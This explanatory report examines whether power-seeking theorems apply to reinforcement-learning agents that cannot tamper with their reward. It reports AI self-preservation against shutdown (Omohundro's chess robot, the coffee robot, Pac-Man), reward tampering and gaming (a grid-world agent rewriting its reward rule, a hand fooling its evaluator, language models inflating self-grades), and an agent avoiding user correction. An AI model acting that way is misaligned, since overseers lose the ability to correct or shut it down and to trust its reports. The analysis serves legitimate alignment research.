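# Do power-seeking theorems apply to agents that cannot tamper with their reward?

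## What are reward tampering and power-seeking, and how are they related?

Reward tampering and power-seeking worry researchers who study how to keep advanced AI systems under control. Both ideas belong to reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that scores its behaviour, raising its score without doing the task. It seeks power when it moves into a position from which it could achieve more things, for instance by keeping its operators from switching it off. Some researchers have proved theorems about when seeking power is an agent's best course. Others have designed agents that cannot tamper with their reward, or have no reason to. It isn't obvious whether the theorems apply to agents built to these designs.

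### The model behind both

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that picks an action at each time step and then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state and that action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a robot vacuum cleaner's state could be the positions of the dirt and of the objects in its way. The robot's actions might include driving forward and turning, and the same action can lead to different states because a wheel can slip.

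The model assumes that time comes in steps, that the agent freely chooses its actions, and that the probabilities stay the same over time. Everitt and colleagues think these assumptions roughly fit the world. For an agent that can affect more of the world than a vacuum cleaner can, they propose treating the whole physical universe as the state.

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state. Suppose a dirty rug is one step from the robot, and a much dirtier living room is two steps away, through a corridor. The battery will last for only one of the two jobs, so the robot must choose between them. The reward function assigns 4 to the state in which the robot has just cleaned the rug, 10 to the state in which it has just cleaned the living room, and 0 to every other state.

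That depends on the discount rate γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so from the hall the rug is worth 4γ and the living room 10γ². If γ is 0.9, these values are 3.6 and 8.1, and the robot should head for the living room. If γ is 0.2, they are 0.8 and 0.4, and it should stop at the rug. The preference switches at γ = 0.4. An agent is more farsighted the closer γ is to 1, and looks only one step ahead when γ is 0.

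A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. It is optimal if no other rule does better on average under the given reward function and discount rate, so changing either can change which policy is optimal. The robot above, for example, has one optimal policy at a discount rate of 0.9 and a different one at 0.2, in the same house with the same dirt. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which contains the theorems at issue here, uses optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents. Everitt and colleagues instead add up undiscounted rewards over an episode of fixed length, but the difference hardly matters for the basic ideas.

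### Instrumental goals

The charging dock isn't part of the robot's reward function, but a robot with a good policy will still visit it, because it can't clean with a flat battery. Charging is an instrumental goal, meaning the agent pursues it for the sake of something else. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event in turn increases the reward the agent observes. A robot rewarded for clean floors would gain if the family took off their shoes at the door, but this isn't an instrumental goal for the robot because it can't make them do so.

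Turner and colleagues call an action convergently instrumental if it serves a range of objectives rather than only one. They give the example of Atari games, where staying alive helps both an agent trying to finish the game and an agent whose only objective is curiosity.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made an influential early argument that this pattern would hold for advanced AI in general. He called the shared tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless a system's designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, illustrated the argument with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so any action that allows someone to turn it off scores very badly by its own standard, and a sufficiently capable robot will act to prevent it. The robot also has reason to acquire space, time, energy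 and matter, because they help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses out. Omohundro expected it to try to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later condensed the shutdown argument into a single conditional about chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. In the version that Turner and colleagues quote, certain intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The chess robot, for example, stays on because doing so helps it win. The thesis does not require an agent to fear death or enjoy being in charge.

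Turner and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador and Melanie Mitchell as suspecting that this worry comes from reading human instincts into machines. An informal argument about a chess robot is unlikely to persuade someone who holds that view, which was part of the reason for stating the claim mathematically.

### Tampering with a reward and gaming it

In a textbook MDP, the reward function is part of the problem statement, and no action can change it. In a deployed machine, the agent's actions could change it, because the reward function is a program on a computer that relies on sensors and that people may revise over time. Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement the reward process. They distinguish the rewards an agent observes, which are whatever the process outputs, from the intended rewards, which would encourage the agent to do the task.

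Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences its reward process, which weakens or breaks the link between observed reward and task. The agent can change the reward function, as a vacuum cleaner would if it rewrote its own program so that every floor scored 10. Or it can corrupt the function's input, for example by jamming the dirt sensor so that it always registers a clean floor. People also call this kind of behaviour "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.

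*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a small grid world in which tampering is easy to observe. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants diamonds. The rule that diamonds earn reward is written in the grid in words that the agent can also push, an idea taken from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by first pushing the reward word so that rocks count, and then collecting rocks. A standard RL agent quickly found this strategy.

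Gaming a reward differs from tampering with it because the agent doesn't interfere with the scoring. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. In a boat-racing game, designers gave an agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Anthropic, the AI developer, describes such behaviour as satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit. In both cases, the reward function stayed as its designers wrote it and measured the situation correctly, but they had written the wrong function.

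One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a better reward function would have helped. It would have helped with the Lego arm, because flipping would no longer earn reward if the reward depended on the right arrangement of blocks. In the grid world, the reward function already correctly rewarded diamonds, but the agent got rid of it.

Researchers use the term "reward tampering" differently. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the problems within specification gaming, while the grid-world researchers treat gaming and tampering as two types of "reward hacking". The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues excludes gaming from tampering. The last usage is the helpful one here, because an agent that never tampers in this sense can still game a badly written reward function.

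Some cases fall near the line between gaming a reward and tampering with it. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. They present it as gaming a learned reward, but the hand succeeded by distorting what the evaluator could see, which looks much like tampering with the inputs. They also imagine a traffic system that could please its users either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both strategies earn high reward, but only the nudging changes the preferences the system is supposed to satisfy.

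### Power and the off switch

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They start from intuitions such as money being power and a person in handcuffs having very little of it. Their formal measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a given state across many reward functions. An action seeks more power than an alternative when it leads to states where the agent has more of this ability.

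Shutdown is the standard example because permanently shutting down leaves an agent with only one possible future, whatever its goal. A running agent usually has several, and it can often shut itself down later if that turns out to be best. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power relative to shutting down.

Power-seeking in this sense includes a lot of harmless behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner that waits in the hall, where it can reach every room, seeks power compared with one that shuts itself in a cupboard. Power-seeking is worrying when the agent's extra options leave people worse off. Turner and colleagues cite Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

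### Would an agent that cannot tamper still seek power?

A single act can be both reward tampering and power-seeking. An agent that breaks into the computer holding its reward program has gained control over part of the world and tampered with its reward. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of tampering, while Omohundro expected nearly every capable system to protect its goals from change because doing so helps it achieve them. So an agent that locks its operators out of the settings menu could be classed as tampering with its reward or as seeking power.

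Does an agent still have reason to seek power if it cannot change what earns it reward, or has nothing to gain by trying?

One intuition is that an agent that cannot tamper with its reward has much less reason to seek power, because tampering is what makes control over the world so attractive. Cleaning a floor takes an hour and some electricity, and doesn't require control over people. But an agent that tampers with its reward can keep the number in its computer's memory at the maximum for as long as it controls the computer. The people most likely to take the computer back are the ones who wanted the floor cleaned, so the agent has a reason to keep them out indefinitely, which an agent that just cleans the floor seems to lack.

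Research on idealised agents gives this some support. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward to signal that something about the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and no observation can refute this. It then has an incentive to intervene in how the reward arrives. If most of the danger comes from reward tampering, making tampering impossible should remove most of the danger.

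The rats are an awkward case for this view. They had direct control over their reward, but they just pressed the button and did not stockpile food or guard the apparatus. A defender can answer that rats do not plan far ahead, and that a farsighted agent would see the need to protect the button. That is plausible, but it means that tampering does not lead to power-seeking by itself, because the agent must also plan ahead.

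The opposing intuition is that more control makes any goal easier to reach, wherever the reward comes from. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off. This incentive comes from the goal of delivering actual coffee and does not involve tampering with a reward signal.

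Omohundro's chess robot bears on both intuitions. In the 2008 talk, he supposed that the robot keeps an internal register of games won. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. He argued that the robot would not be tempted to do this if its goal concerned what happens in the world. But he also said that the chess robot will protect itself from being turned off, because it would miss games. On his account, preventing wireheading does not change the robot's resistance to shutdown. This thought experiment assumes a robot for which more chess is always better.

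Which intuition is closer to the truth affects how much protection a defense against reward tampering provides. Everitt and colleagues describe their designs as robust to arbitrary increases in an agent's capability, but only from the perspective of reward tampering. If tampering is the main source of power-seeking, the designs would also prevent much of that, which is more than they claimed. Otherwise, an agent could never tamper with its reward and still resist its operators' attempts to shut it down.

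Neither intuition can settle this as it stands. Not every goal favours control, since a reward function that rewards an agent only for being off makes shutdown its best option. An agent that looks only one step ahead may also have no reason to keep its later options open. These cases still allow a weaker claim, that most goals or a wide range of them favour control, but that claim is too vague to test against a particular agent until someone specifies how to count goals.

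## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The claim that most goals favour control requires a way of counting goals, and Turner and colleagues supply one. They fix an environment, an MDP with finitely many states, and ask which choices are optimal as the rewards vary.

The theorems compare two parts of an environment, where the larger part offers every kind of future that the smaller one does, and more. Swapping rewards between the two parts turns any goal that favours the smaller part into one that favours the larger. This is why most goals favour the larger part. Most of the work is in defining "kind of future" and "most" precisely.

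### Visit distributions

A policy and a starting state together settle how much time the agent spends in each state. A visit distribution records this as a list with one number per state. Being in a state now adds 1 to that state's number, being there one step later adds γ, two steps later γ², and so on. If the environment is partly random, each step adds only the probability of being there. In symbols, the entry for a state s′ is

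f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s′ at step t)

Suppose the vacuum cleaner from the previous section has γ = 0.9 and sits forever with a flat battery once it has finished its one job. If it heads for the living room, its visit distribution has 1 for the hall, 0.9 for the corridor, 0.81 for having just cleaned the living room and 7.29 for the flat battery. If it stops at the rug, the entries are 1 for the hall, 0.9 for having just cleaned the rug and 8.1 for the flat battery. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so the agent's policy determines only how this fixed total of discounted time is divided among the states.

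A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The living room gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the rug gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, as before. In vector form, the value is V = f · r, where f is the visit distribution and r is the rewards. The optimal value is the largest such product among all the visit distributions the agent can bring about from its current state.

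Writing value this way puts the agent's goal entirely in r. The available visit distributions depend on the environment, the starting state and the discount rate, but not on the goal. We can therefore say that an agent has more options in one state than in another, and we can shuffle the rewards while the options stay fixed.

### A small environment

The running example in the paper has eight states and no randomness. From the start, the agent can move straight into a terminal state, which can stand for shutdown, or it can go left or right. The paper labels the states with arrows, but plain names are easier to follow:

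- Off is the terminal state.
- Going left leads through a left gate to L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 forever, but from L2 it has to step back to L1.
- Going right leads through a right gate to R1 and R2. The agent can stay forever at either one, or move between them.

The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay at R2 and can't stay at L2.

An agent on the right could alternate between R1 and R2 forever, but no reward function makes this strictly better than every alternative, because the agent would do at least as well by staying at whichever of the two has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and their proofs can ignore it. Alternating between L1 and L2 isn't dominated. The agent can't stay at L2, so alternating is the best plan on the left if L2 has the higher reward.

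### POWER

POWER starts from the agent's optimal value, averaged over many reward functions. This plain average has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the budget of discounted time does. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the first reward and rescale what is left:

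POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value from state s under the reward function R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Someone has to choose that distribution.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the off state collects the reward R(off) at every step, for a discounted total of R(off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first reward leaves γR(off)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(off). R(off) averages 1/2, so the POWER of the off state is 1/2.

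An agent at R1 can spend every later step at R1 or R2, whichever has the higher reward. By the same algebra, R1's POWER is the average value of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. Neither figure depends on γ.

L1 is in between. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step, and the formula becomes (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9 and falls towards 7/12 (about 0.583) as γ approaches 1.

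POWER is the reward per step that an optimal agent receives from its next move onwards, averaged over the reward functions it might have. It can't exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over the same reward functions. An agent reaches that ceiling if every state is one step away and it can stay in any of them. With eight states and uniform rewards, the ceiling is 8/9.

Another result in the paper is that if the agent can move with certainty from one state to another and return in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most 0.01. So a farsighted agent gives up hardly any POWER through a move that it can immediately reverse. This bound doesn't apply to entering the off state, because the agent can't reverse that move.

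POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can give odd results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Their example has five terminal states, two of which can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets an average reward of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent learns to reach the three easy states, and would rise to 5/6 if it learned to reach all five. The agent can therefore gain power in this sense by learning, without changing anything in the world. The theorems below use the original definition.

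A harder problem is that POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. Suppose the agent is certain to have the reward function that gives 1 to the off state and 0 to every other state. Then the off state has POWER 1, the highest possible, and R1 has POWER 0. So any claim that shutdown generally means less power has to be a claim about distributions in general.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

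Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same reward values to the states in a different order. The set of all these rearrangements, together with the original function, is called the function's orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example based on the video game Pac-Man. Their paper extends the earlier theorems beyond optimal agents, but the example works for optimal ones. Pac-Man can die at once to a nearby ghost, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. One outcome is worth 10, another 5 and the last 0, which gives an orbit of six:

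| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two cases and survival in four. The counts are the same for any three different numbers, because each outcome gets the largest one equally often.

The formal definition is weaker than this. One option is better than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which the first option never loses.

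The definition of "most" ignores ties. A reward function that gives every state the same reward, for example, is the only member of its orbit and favours neither option, so its orbit satisfies the definition automatically. "Most" therefore guarantees only that the first option is at least as good as the second under at least half of the reward functions in each orbit.

An even split also satisfies the definition, so "most" can hold in both directions at once. This would happen if the left and right sides of the small environment were exact mirror images. Each theorem therefore has a second part, which adds a condition under which the reverse claim fails. The larger side then strictly wins the vote in at least one orbit, though the theorems don't establish by how much.

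The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, which have orbits of their own. The uniform distribution used above treats all states alike, so rearranging the states doesn't change it, and its orbit has only one member. A claim about most distributions in an orbit therefore holds for the uniform distribution itself.

### The swap at the centre of the proofs

Suppose the agent in the small environment cares only about its long-run average reward per step, and the rewards are 9 at L1, 3 at L2, 2 at R1 and 6 at R2. Going left is better than going right, because the agent can stay at L1 and get 9 per step, but can average at most 6 on the right.

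Exchanging the rewards of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2, gives L1 a reward of 2, L2 a reward of 6, R1 a reward of 9 and R2 a reward of 3. The agent can now earn 9 per step by staying at R1. The best it can do on the left is alternate between 2 and 6, for an average of 4, so the swap has reversed its preference.

When right is better to begin with, the swap doesn't always make left better. If the rewards are 3 at L1, 6 at L2, 2 at R1 and 9 at R2, going right earns 9 per step on average and going left earns 4.5. After the swap, the rewards are 2 at L1, 9 at L2, 3 at R1 and 6 at R2. Right is still better, by 6 to 5.5, because the agent can't stay at L2 and collect 9 at every step.

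The general proof follows the same pattern. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some relabelling of the states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The relabelling can only swap states in pairs or leave them unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original labels. The right side of the small environment contains a copy of the left.

Take any reward function for which the best future on the left is worth strictly more than the best one on the right, and swap the rewards according to the relabelling. The right side now has a copy of the left side's best future, with the same rewards along the way, so the right is worth at least what the left was worth before. By assumption, that is more than the right was worth before. And the left can't now be worth more than the right was, because every future on the left has a copy on the right which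 had those rewards before the swap. Altogether:

right after ≥ left before > right before ≥ left after

So the swapped reward function strictly favours the right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each member of the orbit that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right. The members that favour the left therefore can't outnumber those that favour the right.

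This argument assumes that the agent picks the best available future and that any state could have any other state's reward. It doesn't use anything about the content of the goals.

### What the four results cover

The paper has four main results of this kind, and they compare different things.

| Result | What it compares | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The POWER of two states | Any γ from 0 to 1 |
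| Proposition 6.9 | Two actions, by the POWER they lead to and by whether they are optimal | Any γ from 0 to 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | Two sets of final destinations | Long-run average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | One final destination against all the others | Long-run average reward only |

Proposition 6.6 compares two states, s and s′. If the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over reward functions, provided the possible rewards are bounded. If s also offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, then the reverse claim, that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most of these reward distributions, fails for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

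In the small environment, R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for most distributions, and each has at least as much as the off state for most distributions. The distributions that rank L1 above off need not be the ones that rank R1 above L1, so the proposition does not show that most distributions put all three in that order. It also does not show what an optimal agent does, and Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

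**Proposition 6.9** deals with a choice between two actions, a and a′, in the same state. Its main condition is that the futures beginning with a contain a copy of the futures beginning with a′. Each of its two conclusions then needs one more condition:

- For most bounded distributions, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ on average, provided that the agent can't return to the present state after taking a′.
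- For most reward functions, a is optimal if either of the two is, provided that the agent can get to the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions now, or an action with the same effect.

Going right meets all these conditions when the alternative is going left. Turner and colleagues also suggest that an optimal robot will tend not to break a vase as its first move, because an intact vase leaves it more options.

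However, the proposition can't compare going right with entering the off state. The right side has more places to end up, but none of its futures exactly copies the one that off provides. An agent that chooses off is in its permanent state after one step, while an agent that goes right has to pass through the gate first. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real environments will rarely have the symmetries that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require.

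The two remaining results avoid the problem because they concern agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to letting γ approach 1. A delay of one step or a thousand does not change that average.

These results replace visit distributions with the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. The small environment has six of these. The agent can end up in the off state, at L1, at R1 or at R2, or it can alternate forever between the two L states or the two R states. Only the alternation between R1 and R2 is never strictly best.

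**Theorem 6.13** compares two sets of these destinations. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and no other destination worth considering shares a state with either. Then for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward can end up in the larger set if it can end up in either. The reverse claim fails if the larger set also has a destination outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function.

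The theorem needs the condition about shared states because an optimal destination has to beat every alternative in the environment. If some third destination shared states with the two sets, swapping rewards could raise its value too, and it might beat both. In the small environment, the only other destination is off, which shares no states with the left or the right, so the theorem applies.

For uniform rewards, the best destination is on the right for about 47% of reward functions, on the left for about 29%, and off for about 24%. These figures are calculated from the definitions and do not appear in the paper. The best destination is on the right more often than in either other place, but for more than half of reward functions it is not on the right. The theorem compares only two sets of destinations, so it does not guarantee that one set will contain the best destination more often than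 all the others combined.

Corollary 6.14 compares any single 1-cycle, a state where the agent can remain forever, with all other destinations. If the agent can also reach another 1-cycle, then for most reward functions some other destination is at least as good as the chosen state. The reverse claim fails if there is a third 1-cycle.

This applies to every 1-cycle. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room tends not to finish in any particular spot, such as the exact centre, but it may pass through that spot on its way to another. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave the off state. If the agent tends to end up somewhere else, it must therefore tend not to enter the off state at all.

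The argument for shutdown avoidance matters most for the rest of this report. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with a position in Pac-Man where moving left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of possible destinations open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward doesn't go left, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

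Corollary 6.14 concerns average reward, so it doesn't directly cover an agent with a discount rate γ slightly below 1. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work.

### From a half to three quarters

A guarantee of "at least half" is weak when an agent can go to thousands of places and die in only one way. Turner and colleagues suspected that the tendency would be stronger in environments with more symmetries, but they left the question open.

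In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove a corollary about agents that maximise average reward. It applies when such an agent can reach a given 1-cycle and n others. In every orbit, at least n times as many reward functions favour ending up elsewhere as favour the given 1-cycle. If ties are included, avoiding that 1-cycle is optimal for at least n out of every n + 1 reward functions in the orbit.

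The small environment has four 1-cycles (off, L1, R1 and R2), so n is 3. For at least three quarters of every orbit, avoiding the off state maximises average reward. The original corollary gave only one half for the same environment.

The proof uses several swaps instead of one. If off is the best destination under a reward function, exchanging the reward of off with that of L1 gives a reward function that favours L1, and exchanges with R1 and R2 give two more. The important step is to show that these three differ from one another and from the results of swapping any other reward function that favours off. Each member of the orbit that favours off can then be matched with three members that favour L1, R1 or R2, with none of those matched twice.

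Under uniform rewards, the calculation above gives about 76% for avoiding off, just over the three-quarters bound. The excess comes from the option of alternating between L1 and L2, which the corollary excludes because it isn't a 1-cycle.

The fraction can get very close to 1 in a large environment. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. But the fraction depends on the number of alternatives, so no single figure applies to agents in general.

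### Why "almost all" is wrong

Writers sometimes replace "most" with "almost all" when they describe these theorems. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an artificial general intelligence would seize control from people who might switch it off. Saklakov correctly reports in the introduction that Turner and colleagues proved a result about most reward functions, but claims in the abstract and first proposition that "almost any" or "almost all" reward functions lead to shutdown avoidance.

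In mathematics, "almost all" usually means that the exceptions have probability zero, and the proposition uses the phrase in that sense, since a footnote describes the exceptions as a "measure-zero minority". The proof sketch also attributes to Turner and colleagues the claim that the exceptions have a probability smaller than any positive number, but their theorems contain no such result.

It would also be false. If each state in a finite environment gets an independent uniform reward, the off state has the highest reward with probability 1 divided by the number of states. When it does, an agent that maximises average reward does best to enter it. Entering the off state is therefore optimal with probability at least one in a million in an environment with a million states, and about 24% in the eight-state example.

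Saklakov's own model is an even clearer case. At each step, the operators shut the AI down with some fixed probability, unless it has already taken a "confront" action that puts it permanently beyond their control. An AI that never confronts is eventually shut down, so in the long run the AI ends up in one of two states, shutdown or autonomy. Swapping the rewards of those two states reverses the AI's preference between them. By direct calculation, if the agent maximises average reward, exactly half of the reward functions in an orbit that aren't tied favour shutdown and half favour autonomy.

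Saklakov reaches a stronger conclusion elsewhere in the paper by assuming particular rewards. The AI receives a constant positive reward for each step in which it operates and nothing after shutdown. At γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, it would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to escape human control. That calculation is sound for an AI with those rewards, but it doesn't rely on the power-seeking theorems and can't show how common such rewards are.

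"Almost all" is defensible as a rough description of large environments, where there are an enormous number of alternatives to shutdown, and it may well be right for something like Pac-Man. But the claim needs an argument about the number of alternatives, and the theorem that "most reward functions" favour survival doesn't provide one alone.

### What the authors do not claim

Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their agents see the full state of a finite environment and act optimally in it. Most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, and trained systems rarely find the best policy. Random events can also break the exact similarities that Theorem 6.13 requires. Turner and colleagues say only that they expect their main conclusions to carry over despite these differences.

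Turner and colleagues also point out that their method of counting gives every member of an orbit, meaning every rearrangement of a reward function, the same weight. Real designers try to write a good reward function, and they are much more likely to think of some rearrangements than others. If at least half of an orbit favours avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that at least half of the reward functions people write will do so. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but it's a claim about how people design rewards, and no theorem in the paper addresses it.

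The theorems also don't show that the agent will take power away from anyone. POWER measures what one agent can achieve in its environment, and the model doesn't represent people as agents with power of their own. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower other agents.

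Turner and Tadepalli give a similar warning about their more general results and describe a case in which power-seeking would be harmless. People might want a mapmaking robot to stop anyone from deactivating it so that it can finish the job. If the robot's goals match theirs, the theorems' prediction that it will protect itself may be correct without being a reason to worry.

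## What makes an agent unable or unwilling to tamper with its reward?

The power-seeking theorems assume a fixed reward function. Outside the theorems' formal model, an agent "cannot tamper" with its reward only if someone designed it that way, and the phrase can mean three things.

Designers may physically prevent tampering, for example by running the reward program on a computer that the agent can't reach. They may instead make the agent indifferent, so that a change to its reward function doesn't affect how it rates a plan. Or they may base its reward on something it can't influence, such as what its user wanted yesterday.

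The difference matters when a barrier fails. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner finds the password to its reward program. If the password was the only thing stopping it, the robot will now make every floor score 10. An indifferent robot has no reason to use the password, although it might still change the program by accident. A robot whose reward depends on what the user wanted yesterday gains nothing from the password, because editing the program doesn't change what the user wanted.

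### Keeping the agent away from its reward

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing a general-purpose AI agent's rewards is part of the world the agent acts in. Everitt and colleagues mention isolating or encrypting the reward process, but don't expect this to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

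Small language models seem to overgrade their own work less when their grades don't set their reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, film reviews and news summaries. In one condition, the model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward was an external score. On the summaries, the models' grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't.

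The remaining gap of 0.55 isn't good evidence that the models were still trying to raise their reward. The external score measured overlap with a reference summary, which tends to be low even for decent summaries, so some gap would probably appear anyway. But Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy it.

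### Tracing paths from actions to rewards

The other designs leave tampering possible but are meant to remove the agent's reason to do it. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to check whether these designs succeed. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow runs from a node to one it can affect, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it acts.

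An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing X only if its diagram contains a path of arrows from one of its actions to X and from X to a reward. In a vacuum cleaner's diagram, such a path runs through the dirt. The vacuum cleaner has no reason to influence the weather, because no path leads there from its actions, or the colour of its indicator light, because no path leads from the colour to its reward.

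A diagram can rule out a goal, but a path in it doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, since an arrow only means that one thing can affect another.

In an ordinary MDP, every path from an action to a reward goes through the state. Everitt and colleagues add a node for each time step's reward function, which the agent or the user may change. This creates a path from the action through the next reward function to the next reward, so a standard agent may aim to tamper with its reward function. It has no such aim if that function already gives every state the maximum reward.

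If every path from X to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to learn more from it, as when a robot switches on a lamp to see where the dirt is.

### The rocks-and-diamonds grid world

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their designs with a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds grid world in which two floor tiles replace the movable words. They run no experiments with it in the paper, but work out what an optimal agent of each design would do. The reward at each step is

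θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either −1 or +1, and the agent flips it by standing on the corresponding tile. The reward function wrongly favours rocks at the start, but if the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects this by setting θ_diamond to +1 and θ_rock to −1. Everitt and colleagues count both stepping on the θ tiles and walking around the user to avoid correction as tampering.

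A standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then receives a reward of 3 per step, whereas the intended reward function would give −1.

### Judging the future by the present reward

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts what will happen and scores the predictions with its current reward function. If Θₖ is the reward function at the current step k and Sₜ is the state at a later step t, then a standard agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and a current-reward agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Setting both numbers to +1 no longer attracts the agent, because it still scores the results by the old numbers.

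But if the user changes the reward function, the agent's behaviour changes too. It might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two kinds of current-reward agent that handle it differently.

A TI-considering agent takes into account that it will later act on whatever reward function it then has. In the grid world, it predicts that after visiting the user it will gather diamonds, which score badly under its current reward function. It therefore avoids the user and both θ tiles, and gathers rocks. As Omohundro's argument about goal preservation predicts, the agent preserves its reward function, even though that function is wrong. It no longer has a reason to inflate its reward, but it still tampers by avoiding correction.

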